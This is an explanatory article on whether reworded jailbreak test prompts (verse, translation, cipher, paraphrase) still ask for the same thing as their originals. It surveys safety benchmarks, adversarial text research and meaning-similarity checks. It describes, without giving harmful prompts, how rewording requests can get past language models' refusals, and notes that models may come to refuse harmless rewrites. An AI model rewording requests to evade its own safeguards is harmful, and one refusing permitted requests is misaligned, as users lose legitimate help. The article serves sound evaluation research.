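# Checking that meaning survives in transformed safety test sets for language models

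## What a transformed safety test assumes

Large language models are trained to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime or for a stranger's bank details. Researchers measure how well that training has worked by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it complies with. Many tests now add a second round, in which the testers rewrite each request as verse, a translation, a cipher or a paraphrase, send it again, and repeat the count. If a model refuses a request in plain English but answers the same request in a poem, its refusal depended on the wording, and a person who wants the harmful answer can get it by rewording the request.

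That conclusion holds only if the request in the poem is the same as in the plain original. Rewriting a precise request as a poem can make it vague or change what is requested, and the model's answer is then poor evidence about the effect of wording. The plain original is called the *seed prompt* and the rewritten version the *transformed prompt*.

### The parts of the test

MLCommons, an industry association that maintains standard tests for AI systems, runs a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its refusals. In version 0.5, MLCommons first sends 1,200 seed prompts, unaltered, to the tested model. Another language model, the *judge*, labels each response as violating or non-violating. An attack generator then turns each seed into several transformed prompts, using role-play, indirection, translation and other known techniques. The tested model answers those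 too, and the judge labels the new responses by the same rubric. MLCommons publishes a score for each set of prompts and treats the difference as the final result.

The judge in this procedure receives the response and the seed, which MLCommons includes as context. In the listed steps, the judge does not receive the transformed prompt, and no step compares that prompt with its seed. So if the attack generator has altered the request, the judge reads the response alongside a different request from the one the model answered, and the label does not show the mismatch.

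The seed prompts come from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts, split equally between a practice set and a confidential set for official grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories, such as privacy, hate, violent crimes, and suicide and self-harm. A tenth of the practice set, 1,200 prompts, is public under an open licence, which makes it a convenient starting point for testing new kinds of rewriting. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues turned 1,200 AILuminate prompts into verse in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), and Galisai, Cifani and colleagues rewrote AILuminate tasks in a wider range of literary and scholarly styles in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026).

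Some adversarial tests don't start from seed prompts. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write 500 adversarial prompts, each with a short rubric of yes-or-no questions for the judges. Scale AI, the company behind the test, pairs each prompt with a benign one to catch models that refuse too much. Such a test measures a rate under adversarial wording, but it has no plain versions of the harmful prompts to compare against, so it doesn't measure how much of that rate the wording caused.

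### The rate and the gap

The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts whose responses the judge labels unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues write it, for any set of outputs X, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i \in X} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{label}(i) = \mathrm{unsafe}]$$

where the bold 1 equals one when the label is "unsafe" and zero otherwise. What earns that label varies. In the poetry study it takes two votes out of three from a panel of judge models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking), and a response can earn it by giving harmful instructions or merely by engaging compliantly with a harmful request. The AILuminate standard asks, for most crimes, whether the response enables, encourages or endorses them. Two attack success rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare even before anyone looks at the prompts.

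Suppose a tester sends 200 seeds to a model and the judge labels 16 responses unsafe, an attack success rate of 8%. The tester then rewrites all 200 seeds as verse, and the judge labels 70 responses unsafe, a rate of 35%. The difference is 27 percentage points. MLCommons calls this difference the Resilience Gap and computes it as the non-violating rate at baseline minus the non-violating rate under attack, which here is 92% minus 65%, or the same 27 points.

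The gap is a net figure. For example, 10 of the 200 requests might have gotten an unsafe response in both forms, 6 only in plain form, and 60 only in verse. That would give 16 unsafe responses to the plain requests, 70 to the poems, and a gap of (60 − 6)/200. The finding depends on those 60 pairs. Each is evidence that verse weakened a refusal only if the poem asks for the same thing as its seed. Otherwise, the pair compares responses to two different requests.

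Testers claim that the comparison isolates the effect of the attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* bases this claim on having one consistent evaluator judge both rounds. Keeping the evaluator and the tested model constant removes two possible sources of difference, but the prompt still changes, and rewording a prompt can change what it requests. Attributing the whole gap to the wording therefore assumes that the request stayed the same.

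Bisconti and colleagues designed their test on the condition that the prompts keep their meaning when converted to verse. They converted the seed prompts to test whether poetic framing alone causes the failures, and reported average attack success of roughly 43% on the converted prompts across 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They instructed the rewriting model, DeepSeek-R1, to keep the task and the hazard category and to add nothing harmful. They concede that writing verse causes some minor drift in meaning. Drift can raise or lower a score, and how minor it was has to be measured.

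### Five things a rewrite can keep or lose

"The same request" covers at least five things, and a rewrite can keep some while losing others. Suppose a harmless seed prompt reads: *Please give me a recipe for a nut-free layer cake, with weights, oven temperature and baking time. It is for my daughter's party, and one guest has a severe nut allergy.* The rewrite in this example is a harmless poem that Bisconti and colleagues print to show the form of their hand-written prompts. Its six lines describe a baker who guards a secret oven and end with a request for the method behind "a cake whose layers intertwine". The poem was not made from this seed, but it is roughly what turning the seed into verse might produce.

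| What could be preserved | In the plain request | In the poem |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard category (here, the topic) | Baking | Baking |
| Specific request | A recipe for a nut-free layer cake | The method for some layered cake |
| Detail a full answer would need | Weights, temperature, time | A description of the steps |
| Severity (here, the cost of a bad answer) | An allergic reaction | A disappointing cake |
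| Apparent purpose of the asker | A parent planning a party | Someone learning a guarded craft |

Only the first row survives intact. The second survives in part, since both texts want a layered cake and only one rules out nuts.

*Request preservation* means that a full answer to either prompt would also answer the other. Reviewers have to check both directions because a vague transformed prompt typically fails in only one. A complete nut-free recipe would satisfy the poem, but so would a description of flour rising and sugar browning, which the parent couldn't bake from. A reviewer who asks only whether the seed's answer would fit the transformed prompt will miss this failure. A transformed prompt that passes in both directions is a *valid item*.

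A *category check* tests whether the transformed prompt stays in the seed's hazard category, so it covers only the first row of the table. Bisconti and colleagues ran one on their poems and discarded under 1%. But the categories are broad. In AILuminate, "nonviolent crimes" includes scams, money laundering, vandalism, labour trafficking and hacking, so a prompt about one of these could become a prompt about another and still pass. The judge might not detect the change either. Ghosh and colleagues tell human annotators to mark a response as unacceptable if it violates the rules of any category, whatever the prompt's category.

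Severity can change while the topic and type of request stay the same, for example when a question about a small sum becomes one about a large sum. The attack success rate doesn't measure this change, because it counts every unsafe label once. Under the AILuminate standard, a model can get the same unsafe label for leaving a disclaimer off some financial advice as for helping someone make a weapon.

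A rewrite can pass the two-way test and still change the apparent purpose of a prompt, meaning who seems to be asking and why. A recipe that serves the parent, for example, would serve a rival baker equally well. Such a change matters under the AILuminate rules, which let a model give generic, high-level information unless the user shows malicious intent, and let a character in a story say things that the model should not say to a user directly. The same response could therefore be acceptable after one prompt and unacceptable after another. The seed prompts also differ in purpose. Of the 1,200 that Bisconti and colleagues used, half represent a "naive" user who asks outright, and half represent a more knowing user who may offer a pretext, such as being an AI-safety researcher. A poem that drops the pretext keeps the category and the request but changes the kind of user.

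Role-play attacks complicate this further because they work by giving a request a new purpose, so a tester cannot forbid that change. It is probably reasonable to record the change in role-play attacks but treat it as drift in a cipher or a translation, since neither method requires a new purpose.

### What a reader can see and what the model can recover

Request preservation is a relation between two texts, and a careful human reader can judge it without running any model. *Comprehension*, the tested model's ability to recover the request from the transformed prompt, can fail even when preservation is perfect.

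If each letter of the cake request is replaced with the one three places later in the alphabet, anyone who knows the rule can recover every word, including the nut allergy. But a model that cannot undo the shift cannot read the request, and will reply with a guess or ask what the user means. If the hidden request had been harmful, the judge would label that reply safe, and the model would get credit for a refusal it never made. The reverse also happens when a model can easily read a language that the tester's reviewers do not know. The reviewers might then throw out an item that the model understood.

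A tester needs to check preservation only once for each pair of prompts, because whether the two prompts mean the same thing doesn't depend on the model being tested. The tester has to check comprehension of each prompt separately for every model, since the largest model in the study may understand a poem that the smallest does not.

A binary "safe" label doesn't show whether the model recognized the request in the prompt. Among the sample responses that Bisconti and colleagues class as safe, one is an ordinary refusal. The other treats the poem as a metaphor for a complex process and offers a few generalities about layers and timing. The model that gave the second reply may have recognized the request and avoided it, or it may have interpreted the prompt as literature and tried to give a helpful answer.

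### Scores that feed public rankings

These scores now circulate well beyond research papers. MLCommons tested 39 models, which its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name, and reported that none scored as well under jailbreak attack as in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read yearly survey of the field, reports that safety performance on AILuminate fell for every model tested with adversarial prompts. MLCommons (2026) has since introduced a "taxonomy-first" method because it considers ad hoc jailbreak tests hard to defend. Sorting attacks by type should make tests easier to compare, but it does not show whether a particular rewrite preserved the original request.

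On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, launched a public Safety Index. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents the index as a guide for users and decision-makers choosing a model. The index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests, including FORTRESS, and the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". The overall score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

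The article's introduction describes the rewording only with that general phrase; a later section covers the techniques. The headline score doesn't show whether the company checks its reworded requests for changed meaning, and the short description isn't evidence that it doesn't. A reader who wants to treat the ranking as a measure of robustness to wording needs to know which techniques the company used and how, if at all, it checked for changed meaning.

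The check also matters more for this index because Artificial Analysis deliberately draws its harmful and harmless requests from the same types of harm, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject. Two requests in the same category can therefore have opposite correct responses. If rewording made a harmful request harmless but kept its subject, a category check would not detect the change, and a model that answered the request would lose points on one half of the score for behaviour that the other half rewards.

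## What earlier research on adversarial text found about changed meaning

From about 2018 to 2023, researchers argued over the problem of changed meaning in a simpler setting than chatbots: text classifiers. A text classifier is a model that reads a text and gives it one of a few labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. To test one, researchers changed a few words in a review that it had labelled correctly and looked for a version that it would label differently. They called that version an *adversarial example* and usually claimed that it meant the same as the original.

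The idea came from image recognition, where a tester can alter pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and a model may still mistake a panda for a gibbon. In text, a reader can see every changed word, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### When the changed label is the right label

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, the attack at the centre of the later debate. TextFooler's targets included BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapted to many classification tasks. The program deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the classifier's score moves, to find the words the label depends on most. Starting with the most important word, it looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, lists of numbers that place synonyms close together. It discards neighbours that are the wrong part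 of speech or that change the sentence too much by an automatic similarity score. It then swaps in one of the rest and moves on to the next word, until the label changes. Jin and colleagues reported that the resulting texts kept their meaning, their grammar and the class that people would give them.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes examples of film reviews altered by TextFooler. In one, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack, but the new label was arguably right, since someone who calls a film baffling and sappy is not recommending it. In another review, TextFooler replaced "hardly memorable" with "just memorable", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive.

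Here f(x) is the classifier's label for a text x, and O(x) is the label a careful human reader would give. The attack starts from a text that the model labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x), and searches for a rewritten text x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model has made an error only if f(x′) ≠ O(x′). If the swaps don't change the human label, any change in the model's label is an error. But if they turn a positive review into a negative one, the human label changes too, and the model's new label is correct if it matches. The program checks only whether the model's label changed, so it counts both cases as successes.

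Researchers in the field knew about this problem. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an attack must not change the correct output, but few of the works it covered had considered this requirement. Without it, attacking a model is trivial. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Elephant in the Room* that a program could beat any sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

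### Four constraints, and how to ask about meaning

Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints that attackers claim to meet into four kinds. They illustrated each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it. *Semantics* requires the meaning to stay the same, so "a winter's day" fails. *Grammaticality* rules out new errors such as "I compares thee". *Overlap* limits how many characters may change, which excludes a badly misspelled line even if a reader can still decipher it. *Non-suspicion* requires that readers not suspect tampering, so "Am I gonna compare thee" fails because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

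Not every attacker needs to meet all four constraints. Readers of a pirated PDF, for example, may know that someone has altered the file and not care as long as its meaning is unchanged, so the attacker has to preserve semantics but can ignore non-suspicion.

The group then checked whether two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met the constraints they were said to satisfy. GeneticAttack, the earlier of the two, uses a genetic algorithm to search for word swaps. Ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset.

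Earlier studies often asked people how *similar* two texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that people call two passages similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead showed people the passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark.

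TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. For a typical pair, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer, so a panel of two or three might easily have reached a different conclusion.

Workers can misunderstand even a well-worded question. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. In a first run, many workers agreed that it does for "good" and "bad", apparently because they considered whether both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining the difference between fitting a sentence and preserving its meaning. They also included pairs with known answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who answered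 these strangely. They warned that people who compare two long documents won't examine the details and so will tend to approve the changes.

### What happened when the thresholds went up

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler that searches in the same way but accepts fewer swaps. They raised the minimum similarity between the old word and the new one from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 is the maximum, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole passages, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. They had used surveys to set both similarity thresholds at the levels where raters on average agreed that the meaning survived.

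The table gives the results against BERT. "Success" is the share of texts for which the program found a version that changed the label. SNLI and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another, and the group collected no human ratings for them.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, strict attack | Success, original attack | Success, strict attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
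| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The grammar check accounted for little of this drop, since switching off only that check raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset. Switching off only the word-similarity threshold brought it back to between 53% and 87%, which shows that the original attack had depended heavily on words that were not close synonyms.

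Some of the lost successes may have preserved meaning. Hauser and colleagues noted that thresholds this strict also exclude many swaps that people would accept. The rate at which meaning-preserving swaps could fool BERT probably lay between the rates in the two columns, but nobody knew where.

The thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler required a word similarity of only 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on the Movie Review data under the same constraints, and GeneticAttack's method had the higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose thresholds and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. TextFooler had looked stronger because its threshold was looser. A ranking of jailbreak styles could go wrong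 in the same way if the top style is simply the one that changes the request most.

### Attacks that flip the sentiment

Xu and colleagues compared six attacks on sentiment classifiers. They treated whether a rewritten text kept its original label as a separate criterion from similarity, and argued that only people can judge it. For the three best attacks, they drew 50 examples at each of two levels of attack strength, half of them originally positive and half negative. Crowd workers saw the original and rewritten texts together and said whether one was a good paraphrase of the other. When judging sentiment, they saw only the rewritten text, so the original could not influence their answer. Workers also labelled 50 unaltered reviews as a baseline.

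All three attacks succeeded in part by changing the text's sentiment. Xu and colleagues wrote that the programs in a way "cheat", and found this most evident on short Yelp reviews, where reviewers tend to give their verdict in one plain word. They doubted that such examples would help train a better classifier, since the examples expose no weakness in the old one.

The evidence for a steady trade-off is weaker. For two of the three attacks, TextFooler and HotFlip, workers agreed with the original sentiment *more* often at the higher attack strength. With 50 texts per condition, that could be chance. The study shows that sentiment flips occurred, but not how quickly they become more common as attack strength increases.

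### How much was invalid: 97%, 90% or 28%?

Three later groups tried to count the invalid examples, but each counted something different, so their headline figures vary widely. Hauser and colleagues put the share at 96% to 99%, another group at around 90%, and a third at 28%.

Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual word swaps rather than whole texts. For each of four attacks on BERT, workers saw 100 swaps with a few words of context and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, "somewhat agree". BAE has BERT itself propose words to fill a gap in the text, and a word that fits can mean the opposite of the one it replaces. Only 3% of BAE's swaps scored above 5.

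An attack usually changes several words, so they estimated the share of texts in which every swap is acceptable:

$$p(\text{valid text}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,q^{i}$$

Here p(i) is the share of texts with i swaps, N is the largest number of swaps allowed, and q is the share of acceptable swaps. If q is 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three swaps has a 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance. Over all texts, this gave a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues thought this made their estimate generous, because people are less likely to accept several changes than one. But acceptable swaps may cluster in texts that are easy to reword, which would make the true share higher.

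The researchers also found a flaw in TextFooler that matters for anyone who rewrites a text in stages. The program compares each new version with the previous one rather than the original, so a series of small permitted changes can produce a text far from the original. When the researchers made it compare with the original at the same thresholds, its attack success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on a set of news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

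*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, to build a clean benchmark. Its abstract says that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the paper's own breakdown doesn't support that figure. For the word-swapping attacks, automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the successful examples, depending on the task, before any person read them. One filter dropped examples that failed to fool two other models, a test unrelated to meaning. Another dropped texts with more than 15% of their words changed.

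Five workers then labelled each surviving example. Wang and colleagues kept an example if at least four workers agreed and the majority label matched the original. Between 53% and 71% of the word-swap examples that people read failed this test, mostly because the workers disagreed with one another. Workers clearly agreed on a different label for only 18% to 31% of the examples they read.

The lowest figure, 28%, comes from the largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). In it, 378 people read reviews altered by nine attacks, mixed with unaltered reviews. They gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered reviews, but to only 88.78% of the unaltered ones. Since people mislabel some reviews or disagree with the dataset even when the text is unaltered, the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28.

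The nine attacks also differed widely. Participants gave the expected label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which is not significantly worse than for the originals. For BAE and another attack, CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, little better than chance.

About 4% of TextFooler's texts are valid by one method and 86% by another. The datasets differ, but the main reason for the gap is that the methods define validity differently. Hauser and colleagues required every swap to preserve meaning, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues required only that a positive review still come across as positive, or a negative one as negative. A complaint about cold soup can become a complaint about a rude waiter and remain negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues also showed participants both texts and asked whether the original meaning was preserved. On a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), TextFooler averaged 2.47, and the nine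 attacks together averaged 2.11.

The first answer corresponds to a category check, and the second to a check that the request is preserved. A safety tester who confirms only that each poem stays in its hazard category has the equivalent of the 86%, and still doesn't know whether the poems preserve the original requests.

### The opposite error

Most of this research looked for models that change their answer when they should not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite failure, where the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not. In the notation above, O(x′) differs from O(x) but f(x′) still equals f(x).

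In images of handwritten digits, a small change can turn one digit into another, although testers usually allow any change below a fixed size and assume that the digit stays the same. In one example, a change to 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5 for any human reader, but an overly robust model still answers 3.

To measure the effect, they wrote a program that alters an image of a digit towards the nearest image of a different digit, keeping the change within the size limit. One of them also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results. At the larger limit, which lets each pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

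They then tested a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the standard test images, no change within that limit could move its prediction away from the correct label. On the 100 automatic images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was sound, but it only guaranteed that the model would keep the original label, which was wrong for images whose digit had changed. On those images, every robust model they compared also did worse than an undefended one.

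Something similar can happen in a safety test. If a rewrite turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the model refuses anyway, the test wrongly records a robust refusal. Developers who then train a model to refuse many such rewrites may teach it to refuse harmless poems.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a distance measure that rules this out in general is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a measure always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different ones, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The proof concerns labels and doesn't carry over directly to requests, but it is a reason to be wary of using any similarity score in place of reading the prompts.

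### What defenders of the attacks could answer

Models still fail after the invalid examples are removed. On the cleaned benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the model ELECTRA scored 41.69, against 93.16 on ordinary GLUE. DeBERTa lost the least of the ten systems in the main comparison, but still fell from 92.67 to 60.86. Wang and colleagues had kept only those automatic word swaps that fooled several models, so the low scores were partly a result of this selection. The benchmark also contains tricky examples written by hand. The scores show that valid adversarial examples exist and that different models share the weakness, but they don't measure how often a random faithful rewording causes an error.

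The strict attack of Morris and colleagues supports the same conclusion with smaller numbers, since it still succeeded on 5% to 15% of texts. In one case, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" flipped BERT's classification of the review, and the new classification was clearly wrong.

The other answer is that a real attacker doesn't need to preserve every nuance. Someone spreading a false news story, for example, doesn't care whether the adjectives change. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept this. They think the right criteria depend on who is attacking and what they want, and they said they did not mean to label any attack "worse than claimed". Morris and colleagues also granted that some situations call for fewer or looser constraints.

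But that person cares whether the false claim survives. Hate speech that gets past the filter still fails if no reader recognises it as hateful. So this answer narrows what an attack must preserve to whatever serves the attacker's purpose, and that still needs checking.

Only one of the four constraints, semantics, applies to jailbreaks, and only the part of it that determines whether the answer is useful. Someone who types a disguised request into a chatbot has no human reader to fool, so clumsy grammar, odd vocabulary and a complete change of wording don't matter.

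### From labels to requests

Much larger models have since replaced BERT and its contemporaries, so the success rates above don't describe current models. The objection about changed meaning still applies to newer tests of whether a model refuses, such as the poetry study by Bisconti and colleagues, but the older methods of checking for it transfer less well.

People can recheck the labels in a classifier test. For a sentiment classifier, the tester shows a rater only the altered review, asks whether it is positive or negative, and compares the answer with the original label. This takes seconds, and the original can't sway the rater, who hasn't seen it. A request in a safety test has no comparable label. Its hazard category is about as coarse as "negative", so two prompts can share a category and still ask for different things. Someone has to compare the requests themselves, without a short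 list of answers to choose from.

Rewriting a text as verse also changes far more of its words than substituting synonyms does. TextFooler altered about 19% of the words in the Movie Review sentences, and Wang and colleagues considered a 15% change enough to discard an example. A poem may keep hardly any of its seed's words, so highlighting the differences would not help a rater. Morris and colleagues warned that people overrate how well meaning is preserved when two texts share most of their words. With poems this bias could reverse, and raters might underrate a faithful poem because so few of its words match the seed.

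Poems do not necessarily lose the request more often than TextFooler lost the meaning. TextFooler picks words by their position in a table, while a language model that writes a poem can follow an instruction to keep the request. Much of the risk depends on how the tester selects results. The earlier programs searched for whatever changed the label, and changing the meaning is one of the easiest ways to do that. A tester who tries many versions of each seed and keeps those that get an answer also selects for changed meaning, because softening a request is an easy way to get it answered. Rewriting each seed only once avoids this selection. An automatic similarity check may not help much, since a search can also exploit its errors. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that earlier evaluations had not tried attacking such checks directly.

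Safety testers have one advantage over researchers who test classifiers, because a chatbot's answer reveals something about the question it was answering. A classifier outputs only a label, and a change from positive to negative looks the same whether the model made an error or correctly classified a text whose meaning had changed. If a chatbot answers a verse version of the nut-free cake request with a nut-free recipe that includes weights and a baking time, the poem very probably conveyed the allergy. Similarly, a harmful answer that meets the seed's request is some evidence that the transformed text preserved that request. It isn't proof, because a model can add details that weren't requested in a vague poem. The tester also has to compare the answer with the seed to get this evidence, and a refusal provides none.

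## Methods for checking that two prompts ask for the same thing

A test with 1,200 seeds and several rewrites of each contains thousands of pairs. Reading them all is slow, so testers leave some or all of the checking to programs. The simplest programs compare topic labels, and the most elaborate give both prompts to a language model.

A harmless example shows how the methods differ. The seed prompt is *Give me the steps to bake a three-layer cake.* There are three rewrites:

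- *How would I bake a cake with three layers, start to finish?* keeps the request.
- *Give me the history of the three-layer cake.* keeps only the topic.
- *Give me the surest way to ruin a three-layer cake.* reverses the aim.

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. The scores for shared characters and shared words are calculated from the sentences. All the other outcomes are illustrative.

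| Check | Request kept | Topic only | Aim reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category (here, cooking) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Shared characters, pass from 0.30 to 0.88 | 0.40, pass | 0.79, pass | 0.80, pass |
| Shared words, no standard pass mark | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors, pass above 0.8 | 0.85, pass | 0.76, fail | 0.88, pass |
| Trained translation score, for German versions | High | Low | Middling |
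| Entailment in both directions | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Rating by a language model | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Rating by people | Pass | Fail | Fail |

### Categories, characters and words

In a category check, a person or a classifier assigns the transformed prompt to a category and compares that category with the seed prompt's. Bisconti and colleagues ran this check on their poems. It catches a rewrite that changes the subject entirely, but all three cake prompts pass because they are all about cooking.

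Character overlap compares the two texts letter by letter. A common version finds the stretches of text that both prompts contain in the same order and computes

$$r = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where M is the number of characters in the shared stretches and T is the total number of characters in both prompts. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used this ratio to select paraphrases of harmful requests. They translated each request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back into English, and accepted the first result with a ratio between 0.30 and 0.88. The upper limit makes sure that the wording has changed. Only the lower limit guards against drift, and it is a weak guard: the faithful cake prompt scores 0.40, close to rejection, while the prompt about ruining the cake scores 0.80. Zhou and colleagues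 didn't rely on the ratio alone, and also had a language model rate each pair.

Counting shared words also ranks the two rewrites in the wrong order. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of distinct words that two prompts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. The faithful rewrite shares 4 of 17 words with the seed, while the unfaithful one, which would harm the cake, shares 7 of 12. Any pass mark high enough to exclude the unfaithful rewrite would also exclude the faithful one.

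### Translating back

A prompt in isiZulu shares almost no words with its English original, so comparing their words is useless until someone translates the prompt back. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, used Google Translate to translate harmful English prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and then back into English. They compared the results with the originals using three scores. BLEU counts the runs of consecutive words that match exactly. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches, and considers word order. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and measures how close the words of one text are to those of the other.

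They set a separate threshold for each score m and language l:

$$\tau_{m,l} = \mu_{m,l} + \sigma_{m,l}$$

Here μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. A prompt had to exceed the threshold on all three scores. Only 47 of 314 single prompts and 55 of 537 multi-turn conversations met this requirement.

The standard is less strict than it looks because it is relative to each language's average. For the conversations, the average BLEU score used as the threshold was 0.79 in Afrikaans and 0.60 in isiXhosa, so a translation scoring 0.65 would pass that part of the check in isiXhosa but not in Afrikaans. If every translation into a language were bad, the least bad would still pass. The selection probably also favours short, plainly worded prompts, which survive round-trip translation more easily than long or idiomatic ones.

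The round trip can hide an error. Suppose the seed mentions the icing on the cake, and the program translates "icing" into German as *Vereisung*, which means ice forming on a surface such as an aircraft wing. This would baffle a German reader, but the usual English for *Vereisung* is "icing", so the returned text matches the seed perfectly.

Back-translation can also add an error that the transformed prompt doesn't contain. German bakers call a cake layer a *Boden*, a word that also means "floor". A correct German prompt about baking three layers could come back as a prompt about baking three floors, and the check would reject a faithful translation. The score depends on both translations, but the tested model receives only the first.

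### Similarity of learned representations

A sentence-embedding model turns a whole text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Texts that occur in similar contexts or on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v of the two prompts:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

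Cosine similarity multiplies two embedding vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, puts sentences from many languages into one vector space, so a tester can compare an English seed prompt directly with its Chinese translation.

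Two prompts can have a high cosine similarity even when they ask for opposite things. Requests to bake a cake and to ruin one involve the same objects and share most of their words. Embedding models also encode each text separately, so the model never compares the two prompts directly. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, point out that the training of these models rewards similarity, which doesn't imply sameness. They used several methods to estimate how often two annotators had named the same medical concept. When they substituted closely related but different concepts, such as a sibling disease or a more general term, the embedding methods' errors on short disease names rose considerably.

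In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a component of an AI agent system that was supposed to block any rewritten instruction whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It approved all 56 rewrites that did not preserve the original meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The lowest similarity among the 56 was 0.832, well above the threshold. Similar components in other software used thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

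No threshold raised the component's balanced accuracy above 58%, even when Frias chose it using the test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful rewrites approved and the share of unfaithful ones blocked, so guessing gives 50%. The component did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". Both errors matter in safety testing, since a rewrite can easily soften a request or drop a number from it.

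Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while a faithful restatement may change nearly every word. In Frias's texts, word overlap, measured by the Jaccard coefficient, was about 0.72 for typical reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. When Frias built pairs with matched word overlap, the two best embedding models scored a paraphrase above a reversal between 79% and 90% of the time, so the embeddings do carry information about meaning. But the best similarity threshold differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, typically by 0.26, so one threshold can't serve both. There is therefore no reason to expect a threshold set on light paraphrases to work on poems.

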